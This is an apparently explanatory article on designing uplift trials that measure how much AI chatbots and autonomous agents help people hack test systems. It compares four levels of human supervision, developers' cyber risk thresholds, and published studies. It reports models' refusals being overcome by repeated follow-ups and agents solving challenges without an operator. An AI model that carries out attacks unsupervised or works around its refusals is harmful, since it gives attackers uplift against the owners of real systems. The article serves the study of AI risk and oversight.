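# Levels of human supervision as treatment conditions in AI hacking uplift trials

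## Uplift trials in hacking and the question of who operates the AI

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. In trials of offensive hacking, participants attack computers that the researchers have set up in a closed test environment. Governments and AI developers are interested in the results because they want to know whether a model would make attackers more capable.

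Uplift is the difference in performance that AI access causes, measured against people without it. Most of the trial's design is meant to show that the AI caused the difference. If participants could choose whether to use the AI, the more motivated or skilled ones might choose it more often, and the researchers would credit the AI with skill that participants already had. Random assignment removes that problem on average. The participants who work without AI form the control group, and their results estimate how the others would have done without it. The researchers also need an outcome that they can score the same way for everyone, usually whether the participant finished within the time limit.

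With a yes-or-no outcome the calculation is a subtraction:

uplift = (share of the AI group that succeeds) − (share of the control group that succeeds)

Suppose that 32 of 80 people succeed with AI and 20 of 80 succeed without it. The uplift is 40% − 25%, or 15 percentage points. Chance affects these figures, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1 to 29 points. With half as many people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about −5 to 35 points. Because that range includes zero, the researchers would have to report a statistically insignificant result. This means only that they could not distinguish the uplift from chance, and the AI may still have helped.

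Researchers sometimes also measure speed, but only participants who finish have a finishing time. If the AI helps weaker participants finish, the finishers in the AI group will be less skilled on average than those in the control group, so random assignment no longer makes their times comparable. Researchers also need to check that the control group isn't using AI, since search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

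### Flags, ranges, chains and agents

Hacking trials often take their tasks from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which a player recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a test system. The flag makes scoring easy because nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. A cyber range is a larger test environment, a simulated network where people or machines can safely try attacks with many steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the usual ways of measuring what AI can do in this field, and lists uplift studies separately. The distinction matters because a CTF or a range can test a model with no human present, and the resulting score has no control group, so it does not directly measure uplift.

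An attack chain is the sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's final goal. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin that starts just before first access. The attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs a lasting foothold, opens a channel to control it, and finally carries out the attack's goal. An attacker who fails at one stage may never reach the next, so success at a single CTF is weak evidence about a whole operation. This is also why Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers, since help with a stage that was already easy changes little.

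An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. The model itself only produces text, so software runs each command it writes and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the allotted time or money runs out. A chatbot can use the same model, but a person has to run the commands and give the output back to it.

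### One flag, four conditions

In a harmless example of such a trial, the organisers put a server on a closed network, give it a deliberate weakness and hide a random string in a file that ordinary visitors cannot open. The operator (the human who uses or directs the AI) sits at a workstation that can reach the server and has four hours to submit the string. The control group gets the same server, workstation and time, with manuals and an ordinary search engine to help.

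Under *chat-only advice*, the AI answers questions and the operator carries out every action. She describes the server's output to the AI, reads the reply and types the next command. If she misunderstands the advice or cannot get a program to start, the AI cannot carry out the step for her.

Under *per-action approval*, the AI is an agent with access to the workstation. It proposes each action and carries it out only after the operator agrees, so she may type nothing except her approvals.

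In *goal-level direction with takeover*, the operator starts by giving the agent a single instruction, to recover the flag. The agent then plans and acts without asking. The operator can watch, redirect the agent when it has spent half an hour on the wrong file, or do part of the work herself and hand the task back.

In an *unsupervised run*, the agent receives the same goal and a budget, and gets no human help until it stops. The operator then finds out whether the agent captured the flag.

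The arrangements differ in their level of supervision, meaning how much of the planning, approving, correcting and executing the operator keeps. When a trial randomly assigns participants to these arrangements, each one becomes a condition, or arm, of the trial. The server, the flag and the time limit are the same in every arm.

### Why "AI access" no longer names one condition

When most people used language models only as chatbots, a trial could have an arm called "AI access" and readers would know roughly what it involved. Now chatbots and agents are both in ordinary use, and a result for one need not hold for the other. At the research institute RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found mostly insignificant uplift among people with access to AI chatbots, whereas Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues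 (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, saw an agent solve each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance. The agent also ran on newer models than the chatbots had. The two results therefore show that the older finding was out of date, but not how much of the change came from better models and how much from having an agent do work the person had done. To separate the two, a trial would have to use the same model in every arm and vary the level of human supervision.

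There is some reason to think that supervision matters in its own right. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company linked the recent gains in particular to models' ability to work on their own for longer. Current models score higher, but the explanation is still relevant because a chat-only trial, in which a person has to type every attempt, would mostly miss the benefit of an AI that can keep trying for hours.

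The conditions can also differ in the kind of uplift they produce. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish *capability uplift*, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, where it increases the speed and scale of attacks. They put the new risks from autonomous systems in a third category. Having to approve every action limits how many agents an operator can run at once, whereas an operator who leaves the runs unsupervised can start twenty. A trial that gives each participant one server will therefore detect capability uplift but could easily miss throughput uplift, whichever AI the participants have.

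A vague condition does further damage if participants may use the tool however they like, because the measured uplift is then an average over different kinds of use. Take some invented numbers. Three quarters of the AI group treat the tool as a chatbot and gain 5 percentage points from it; the remaining quarter let it act as an agent and gain 45. The trial reports

0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 45 = 15 points,

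which describes nobody in it. A second team repeats the trial with the same model and the same server, but its participants happen to split evenly, and it reports 25. The two teams might spend a long time looking for the cause in the model or the server. Nor can the first team rescue its result by comparing the two kinds of user afterwards. Those who let the agent act chose to do so, and they probably differed from the others in skill or confidence before the trial began, which is exactly the problem that random assignment was supposed to remove.

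### Where the developers draw the line

AI developers' rules for deciding how dangerous a model is also consider the amount of human involvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of several areas of risk, and describes them as covering what an AI might "help someone do" or "do on its own". Its threshold for High biological and chemical capability is close to the definition of an uplift trial. A model meets it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021, so the novices correspond to the trial's participants, the model's assistance to the treatment, and the 2021 tools to the control condition.

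OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds refer less clearly to a human user. A model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI's two examples are automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A large uplift from chat-only advice would therefore be only indirect evidence that a model meets this threshold. The Critical threshold explicitly covers models that act without a person. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish "given only a high level desired goal". A High model requires safeguards before release, while a Critical model requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified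 safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also studies "Long-range Autonomy" as a separate research category, defined as the ability to complete a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human".

These phrases describe different conditions. "Without human intervention" fits only an unsupervised run, while "given only a high level desired goal" describes how the work begins and leaves it unclear whether the operator may step in later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, repeats the Critical threshold in its original terms and says the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached it. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, but its *Path to Astra* uses different wording to explain why, saying that the model can find and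 exploit such flaws "without a person guiding each step". An agent under goal-level direction with takeover would satisfy that description even if its operator rescued it several times, but it would fail the original one. Perhaps OpenAI only wanted a plainer sentence, but an evaluator could reasonably choose a different test depending on which version they used.

The original wording may not last. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has continued to use the two levels since then. It rated its GPT-6 Cyber model Critical, after rating the predecessor High, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

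By contrast, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) has a single critical level for cyber, "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches when it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines the comparison as one with "a baseline without generative AI". The framework has no second cyber level for a model that needs no operator. Google treats misalignment separately, as the risk that a model pursues ends its users and developers did not intend and undermines human control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) keeps this arrangement, placing cybersecurity under misuse and covering loss of control in its own chapter.

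So Google's main division is by whose purpose the model serves, while OpenAI's Critical level depends on how much a human has to do. For Google, a criminal who gives an agent a target and leaves it to work alone is still a user receiving uplift. That usage is coherent, but it makes "uplift" cover all four conditions, so a trial that found no uplift from chat-only advice would show very little about whether a model had reached Google's level. Google seems to recognise this, because it aims to test models with the additional software and computing power that people are likely to build around them.

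Anyone who designs or relies on a hacking uplift trial therefore has to ask how to define each condition so that another team can repeat it, and which conditions resemble the way real attackers work. Repeatability and realism can conflict. Researchers can write the rules of an unsupervised run on a page, and a second team can follow them exactly, whether or not any attacker works that way. Letting participants choose when to chat, approve actions, take over or walk away may be much more realistic, but it leaves a second team with no instructions to follow.

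## What separates one level of supervision from another

The four conditions differ in more than how much the operator does, although their names suggest a single scale. Moving from per-action approval to goal-level direction with takeover changes who writes the plan, how often the agent pauses, and what the operator can do when she disagrees with the agent. Any of these changes could explain a difference in results between the two arms. Researchers can only separate their effects if they set each one deliberately.

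### Six variables a trial can set

Two of the variables are who plans the attack and who executes it. The planner and the executor can be different, as when an operator dictates every step to an agent that carries it out.

A trial also has to specify when the agent must wait for the operator. The agent might have to wait before every action, only before a few listed kinds of action, or never.

What the operator sees limits how well she can supervise. She can judge whether a proposed command makes sense if the screen shows it next to the output of the previous command. If she sees only the proposed command, she can still approve it, but she has little information to judge it by.

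When an operator objects to an agent's proposal, the trial's rules may let her refuse it, edit it, or take over the work herself. If she can only refuse, she must rely on the agent to make a better proposal.

The remaining variable, who may stop or restart the work, is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent working alone captures the flag in 30% of runs. If the operator may restart it up to twice after failures, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In this example, restarts more than double the success rate even though the operator gives the agent no advice.

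| | Chat-only advice | Per-action approval | Goal-level direction with takeover | Unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | Operator, with the AI's advice | Agent, subject to refusal | Agent, though the operator sets the goal and may redirect | Agent |
| Who executes | Operator | Agent | Agent, though the operator may do part | Agent |
| When the AI must wait | After every answer | Before every action | When the operator steps in | Never |
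| What the operator sees | Everything she does herself | Each proposal, and usually its result | A running record of the agent's work | The outcome, once the agent stops |
| Editing and takeover | She already has control | Refusal always; editing only if the rules allow it | Both | Neither |
| Stopping and restarting | Operator | Operator may stop; the rules must cover restarts | Operator | Agent or budget ends the run; no restart by the operator |

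The definitions of the four conditions determine most of this table but leave some cells open. The term "per-action approval" doesn't specify whether the operator may edit a proposal. If she may, a skilled operator could rewrite one command after another until the plan was entirely hers, and she would be dictating commands instead of approving them. A novice in the same arm would probably edit nothing. The definition of an unsupervised run also leaves open whether the operator may see a live record of the agent's work, since seeing it doesn't change the condition as long as she can't act on what she reads.

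### Levels of automation as experimental conditions

Engineers faced a version of this problem when computers began to share control of machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with help from a computer. Their ten levels of automation became the model for later scales. The levels assign functions such as selecting, approving and starting an action to either the human or the computer, so approval was already a separate function.

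A single scale of automation poorly describes a machine that does most of one part of a job and little of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gives each part its own level of automation. It also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In a hacking trial, an operator who reviews an agent's commands needs to read quickly and spot mistakes, and someone who is good at typing her own commands may not be good at that.

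In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) used levels of automation as experimental conditions. Their scale has ten levels, each of which assigns four functions to the human, the computer or both: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Seven of the levels appear below, with the closest condition in a hacking trial where there is one.

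| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it | Closest trial condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Control group |
| Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer | None (dictation to an agent) |
| Shared control | Both | Human | Both | None |
| Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer | Per-action approval |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | None |
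| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Goal-level direction with takeover |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Unsupervised run |

Supervisory control and full automation look identical here because they differ only in monitoring, which the human still shares under supervisory control. Chat-only advice is missing because none of the ten levels has both parties generate options and the human alone implement them. Endsley and Kaber were thinking of aircraft, factories and remote-controlled machinery, where a computer that could suggest a plan could usually also carry it out.

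*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an experiment in which thirty university students watched coloured boxes of various sizes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they got there. Students earned rewards for the boxes they eliminated and penalties for those that got through. There were always too many boxes to catch, so the students needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the researchers simulated three automation failures at random moments, each of which left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, they froze the simulation three times and asked questions to measure the student's situation awareness, or how well the student understood what was happening and what would happen next.

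The students processed the most boxes when they planned for themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. Performance was significantly worse when the students and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Who selected the option made little difference to performance, but students had a lower workload and better awareness when the computer selected it.

The ranking changed when the automation failed. Students who had been queueing up boxes for the computer took longer to regain control and processed fewer boxes afterwards, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to the students focusing on future tasks. The ranking by missed boxes was different again. Students missed the fewest under the rigid system and automated decision making levels, although the joint planning in automated decision making had lowered the number of boxes they processed.

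So the best level of automation depended on what the researchers measured and on whether anything went wrong. This suggests that an arm of a hacking trial can do well on time to the flag but poorly on the number of runs that recover from a mistake. The evidence for any one level is thin, though. Thirty students with two failure trials each make 60 trials, an average of six per level, so finding no significant difference between human and computer selection is weak evidence that none exists. The students also understood their task completely, whereas a novice approving an agent's commands may not understand what the commands do. An experiment with coloured boxes can't show how much that matters.

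*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a later thesis about systems that shift functions between human and computer as they run, reports that who has the authority to switch control affects performance, awareness and workload independently of what the computer automates. This matters for the takeover row of the first table, because an operator who decides for herself when to take over is in a different position from one who takes over when the agent asks for help, even if both type the same commands.

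### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". It describes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In that paper, the user is called the *operator* at only one level, whereas in an uplift trial the operator is whoever uses the AI, in any condition.

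"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates all five levels with one agent and one request, a study of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research herself while the agent suggests searches and completes her code. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take control of the agent's work at any time. As a consultant, she comments on the plan and can pause the agent or request changes, but she may have no way to take control or edit the output directly. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as a missing password, or needs her to sign off on a consequential action. As an observer, she can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

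An unsupervised run closely matches the observer role. The off-switch is compatible with that role, since pressing it ends the run without helping the agent. Chat-only advice falls within the operator role, which also covers agents that search or write code on request.

Goal-level direction with takeover combines two roles. The operator is like a consultant in that the agent does most of the planning and she guides it from a distance. But she can also take over the work, as a collaborator can and a consultant may not be able to. Researchers who labeled this condition "consultant" might leave out the takeover button and so test a different condition.

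Of the roles Feng and colleagues describe, the approver is the worst match for per-action approval, despite its name. Under per-action approval a person approves every action, while an approver may go hours without hearing from the agent. Their operator role is closer, since an agent at that level has to wait for approval before it carries out any action it has suggested. But a user in the operator role does the long-term planning, whereas under per-action approval the agent may plan the whole attack. Per-action approval therefore combines the tight control of the operator role, their lowest level, with the agent planning of a much higher level.

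The approver role has no trial condition of its own. An agent might work alone for three hours, ask for a password, and then finish the attack. That run was not strictly unsupervised, but any attacker who had the password would have supplied it in seconds. Feng and colleagues argue, in discussing AI companies' safety frameworks, that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed poses similar risks to one that needs nothing. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the agent every credential at the start. Otherwise they should treat "asks only when blocked" as a fifth condition, because grouping it with either adjacent condition would make the result less clear.

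### Autonomy, tools and capability

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency and capability, two properties that people often confuse with it. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends on the agent's tools. Capability is what benchmarks measure. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The developer can change the level of autonomy without changing the model or tools.

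A trial report therefore has to state all three. An agent may fail an unsupervised run because the model was too weak, because a program it needed was missing, or because it made a mistake that an operator would have caught, and only the last of these reasons concerns supervision.

Keeping the model and tools constant is straightforward for three of the conditions, since the same agent can ask for approval, accept direction or run alone. Chat-only advice is harder to match because only the operator has the tools, so comparing it with per-action approval measures a change in tools and a change in supervision together. An extra arm in which the AI can read the operator's screen but cannot act would partly separate the two by showing how much of the difference comes from the AI seeing the output directly.

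Scales from the security industry tend to combine these properties. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that the industry confuses automated systems with autonomous ones, and he borrows from robotics to build a six-level scale (0 to 5) that separates them. His example is XBOW, an AI system that had topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies. He considers such systems semi-autonomous because they still require human oversight, and puts current "autonomous" penetration testers (tools that attack a system with its owner's permission) at Levels 3 to 4.

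That is a useful correction to marketing, but the rating describes a product, while a trial condition describes what the researchers allow. They could make the same Level 4 tool ask before each action in one arm and let it act without asking in another. The rating also dates from June 2025, and the models inside these tools have improved a great deal since. A maturity model from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, resembles a trial condition even less. It grades the defending organisation, from "Manual Operations" up to "AI Delegation", partly by how much its staff trust AI to make decisions. The level would be the same whether staff withheld that trust because the AI performs badly or because company policy forbids it.

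### Whether the levels form a single scale

The four conditions form a single ordered scale only if, on every variable, the operator's part in the work shrinks or stays the same at each step from chat-only advice to the unsupervised run. The two end conditions fit this pattern, since the operator does the most planning and execution with chat-only advice and none in an unsupervised run.

The two intermediate conditions, per-action approval and goal-level direction, are hard to rank by level of supervision. Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to capture the flag. Under per-action approval, an operator who spends 15 seconds on each proposal spends 50 minutes reviewing. If she approves all 200, the agent carries out the same attack it would have without her. Under goal-level direction, another operator looks at the log for ten minutes in total and sends two corrections, one of which gets the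 agent out of a dead end. She spent a fifth as much time as the first operator but contributed more to the plan. Which of them supervised more depends on whether supervision is measured in minutes of attention or in corrections, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

The conditions are only partially ordered by how much work the human does. Chat-only advice involves the most human work and an unsupervised run the least, but neither middle condition ranks above the other. Endsley and Kaber's ten levels have the same problem. Moving from batch processing to shared control raises the level number but gives some of the implementing back to the human. Kaber later questioned such frameworks, and EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* includes the criticism that the levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

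The box experiment also offers a rough precedent for comparing the two middle conditions. Performance did not differ significantly between "rigid system", where the human selects from the computer's options, and "supervisory control", where the computer selects. But students who had to select understood the state of their task less well, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to the extra burden. If hacking trials had similar results, requiring approval would take up the operator's attention without improving performance much. The results might differ, though, because a language model can propose something absurd that even a tired operator would refuse.

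Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy depends on the levels being ordered. In what they call an *assisted evaluation*, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, then with one who gives feedback, and so on until it passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to reach that rate. An uplift trial instead fixes the involvement and measures the success rate. The assisted evaluation makes sense if each round gives the agent at least as much help as the one before, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that user intervention can sometimes make the output worse. Each round is also a fresh attempt, so an agent may pass the second time by luck, and the evaluator will wrongly credit the user.

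Numbering the conditions from 1 to 4 builds the same assumption into the analysis of a trial. Suppose the four arms, in the order of the table, succeed in 30%, 35%, 60% and 50% of cases. Researchers who treat the conditions as four separate categories and compare them in pairs would see that almost all of the gain came from replacing approval with goal-level direction, and that removing the operator altogether lowered success by ten percentage points. A straight line through the same figures rises by 8.5 percentage points per level, which wrongly suggests that every reduction in supervision makes the attacker more successful.

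## Chat-only advice

In chat-only advice, the operator describes the problem, acts on the model's answer, reports the result and repeats the process. All of the model's information about the situation comes from what she types.

Tang, Janis and colleagues recorded this loop at a 24-hour university capture-the-flag competition (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). They gave 41 participants an AI assistant with a chat window and collected 2,299 messages from 38 of them. The 17 challenges were new, so nobody could look up a published solution. Every participant had the assistant, so the study has no control group and can't measure uplift, but the logs show where the loop tends to fail.

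### Where the loop breaks

Operators often leave out information the model needs. If an operator writes that a command "didn't work" without copying the error message, there are many possible causes, and the model's next suggestion may address the wrong one. One of the competition's challenge writers reviewed six chat logs for Tang and colleagues and found that expert players passed on error messages, relevant output and their own hunches, while a lower-scoring team pasted in output with much less explanation. Telling beginners to provide more context has limited benefit, because they lack the skill to tell which lines of output matter.

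Questions can also be too vague to answer well. Tang and colleagues gave players' prompts 1,430 quality ratings, of which 38% were low and 23% were high. Some players who had run out of ideas just asked for the flag. Players with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for players with little. That gap probably overstates the value of good questions, because the study measured AI experience by asking players how many security challenges they had solved with AI. People who are good at security challenges would score highly on that anyway.

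Sometimes the model refuses to answer, and the operator has to ask again or continue without its help. Refusals were rare in the competition logs, and 91% of them occurred in the chats of people with little AI experience. Tang and colleagues suspect that the users' wording caused many of these refusals. One participant, for example, asked outright for a target's social security number.

Wrong advice that looks right is the hardest failure for an operator to handle. Tang and colleagues counted 214 errors of logic and 182 fabrications in the assistant's replies. An expert might quickly reject such an answer, but players with little hacking experience often kept working on an approach that could never succeed, because each reply suggested a plausible next step. Players could also miss good answers. In 30 cases the assistant came very close to the solution, but the logs clearly show the player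 noticing in only five. In 21 it is impossible to tell whether the player noticed.

A long attack gives the loop many chances to fail. If each exchange has a 95% chance of going well and a single bad one ends the attempt, an operator would get through 20 exchanges about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real operators would do better because they recover from some of their mistakes, but they first have to notice that something has gone wrong.

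### RAND's randomised trial

When models were much weaker, researchers were already asking whether chatbots help hackers. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) broke the question down by phase of attack and type of attacker. Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) included a trial in which people attempted a hacking exercise with and without a Llama 3 model, and Meta found no significant uplift.

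RAND ran its trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Aguirre and colleagues gave about half of the 157 participants access to AI, while the others worked without it. To study attackers below expert level, they grouped participants by skill and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

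Participants had eight hours to work on challenges that formed three attack chains. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain was a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far participants got as well as whether they finished.

Almost nobody completed the more difficult chains, with or without AI, so the trial provides little evidence of how much AI helped with them. When nearly everyone in both groups fails, the uplift in completion is close to zero even if the AI group gets further before failing.

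On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues consider this limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels, since their uplift estimates were generally statistically insignificant. Even an 18-point gain can be insignificant in a trial of 157 people, because dividing them by skill and AI access leaves small groups. If there were about 40 novices in each group, the confidence interval would extend roughly 20 points to either side of the estimate and so include zero. The difference between the novice and technical gains is even less certain because it combines the errors in both estimates.

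Participants who completed a challenge were also faster with AI, by 2.2 times for novices and 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither result was significant. Both figures exclude people who didn't finish, so they may understate the benefit if AI access let some slower participants finish.

AI access helped novices most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but added little at each later step. That makes sense for a chatbot, since an explanation is most useful to someone who doesn't know where to begin, and the novice still has to do the harder work. But the pattern could also appear because the later questions were too hard for most people in either group, which would leave little room for a difference between the groups.

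Refusals were much more common than in the competition logs. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with these safeguards in place, not how much they could have helped if they had answered every question.

### Smaller gains than a finished attack

A trial that counts only completed chains misses the progress of a novice who used to get stuck at the second step and now reaches the fifth. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, counted steps instead. In that trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, either with AI-generated code or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

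The result is less secure than that interval suggests. Che and colleagues also combined the results task by task and estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected if there were no effect. With only eight tasks, this analysis had little power to detect an effect.

Che and colleagues also report that weaker participants closed, on average, 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean. If the researchers identified weaker participants by their scores without AI, some of them had merely been unlucky and would have improved on their next attempts anyway. RAND avoids this problem if it sorted participants by background before they started.

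In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit for novices, although on a narrower task. They studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. An attacker might do this to look for a weakness, but it is only one part of an attack. The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed one program with AI and another without it, and the researchers randomly chose which program each person analysed with AI.

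The outcome was a rate of understanding. Participants wrote up what they had learned, and the researchers scored each write-up out of seven and divided the score by the time taken. AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts, whose rate hardly changed. A novice's rate would double if she went from three points in three hours to four points in two hours, or if she still scored three points but took half as long. Even people who never solve the challenge get a rate, though it can overstate the understanding of someone who writes down a few easy points and stops early.

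The AI in this study was a plugin for a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something people can read. It used GPT-4o by default, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a review of the field. The researchers' summary, published by the French research centre EURECOM, lists six functions, such as explaining a piece of code or renaming its variables, along with a free-form chat. Analysts could therefore get help with the code in front of them without describing it first, so missing context was much less of a problem. This may be one reason the novices gained more than RAND's did. Comparing people with themselves also reduces the noise from differences in skill.

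Even with the plugin, participants followed a false lead from the AI, such as a bug that didn't exist, in about 20% of sessions, and spent up to twice as long as a result. Experts often followed these leads too. Using the function that looked for vulnerabilities was associated with worse understanding, which was not true of any other function. That function was also the closest to what an attacker wants, so the large gain in understanding may not lead to an equally large gain in successful attacks.

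The AI also helped participants produce about 66% more names, comments and other labels for the code. Participants who made more labels by hand tended to understand the program better, but those with more AI-made labels did not. Perhaps people learn by deciding what to call things, or perhaps those who already understood the program found it easier to label.

### The operator as a relay

An operator may stop using the AI as an adviser and just carry out its instructions. Before the competition, 80% of the players in Tang and colleagues' study expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and most said they preferred to understand a command fully before running it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the logs, compared with an average of 16% for refining an answer together, asking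 the AI to confirm an idea and rejecting its suggestions.

Players typically ran the assistant's commands straight away and pasted back the output. The median gap between a suggested command and the message containing its output was 23 seconds. Players had to copy the command, run it and copy the result in that time, so they had little time to think. When the assistant proposed a next step and the player simply agreed, the median gap was 14 seconds.

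Tang and colleagues report that players rejected under 1% of suggested commands and code after reviewing them. They generally give such figures as the median across participants, so a few people could have rejected far more. Their raw counts include at least 23 rejections out of 520 suggestions, or more than 4%. By either measure, players rejected only a small share.

Lower-scoring teams delegated more to the assistant as the competition went on, moving from questions about a particular command to "What should I try next?" Higher-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later divided the harder ones into smaller tasks. Some weak players kept resubmitting the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. One player with no experience in any of the subjects asked the assistant for explanations, applied them in later requests, and finished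 second among the players at that level.

Relaying commands is slower than letting an agent run them, but probably not slow enough to explain why people with chatbots fail. At 23 seconds each, an operator could relay 200 commands in about 77 minutes and more than 1,200 in the eight hours that RAND allowed, not counting the model's reply time. The players in the competition averaged only about 60 messages each over 24 hours, and half of the chats ended within nine messages. Some chats were short because the player found the flag quickly, and players could also work without the assistant. Still, a person who relays commands promptly but gives up after ten minutes gets much less out of a model than software that keeps going until the budget runs out.

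### The same challenges without an operator

Tang and colleagues also gave the 17 challenges to agents working alone. They combined four agent programs with the three Claude models available to the human players. Each combination had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
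|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95 in fees. Tang and colleagues conclude that the human players were often the bottleneck, because they wrote poor prompts and left out context, while the agents handled prompts and context themselves.

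This is better evidence about supervision than RAND's two studies because the people and the agents had access to the same models, but the comparison is still confounded. The proprietary agent had been among the best in an earlier competition for AI systems, and Tang and colleagues tried six prompts with Claude Code and reported the most successful. The agents also had the advantage of restarts. Many of the human players were beginners, and 17 of the 41 in the study had never entered a CTF. The study also did not randomly assign people to relay commands or to leave an agent alone.

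The table also shows that results depend heavily on the surrounding software. The same Sonnet model solved between 3 and 12 challenges, depending on the program. The two best programs let the model use ordinary tools directly and install new ones, while the NYU and Cybench agents had more restricted tools. Haiku, the weakest model, solved only 3 challenges even with the best program. The human operator can be the bottleneck only if the model's advice is good enough.

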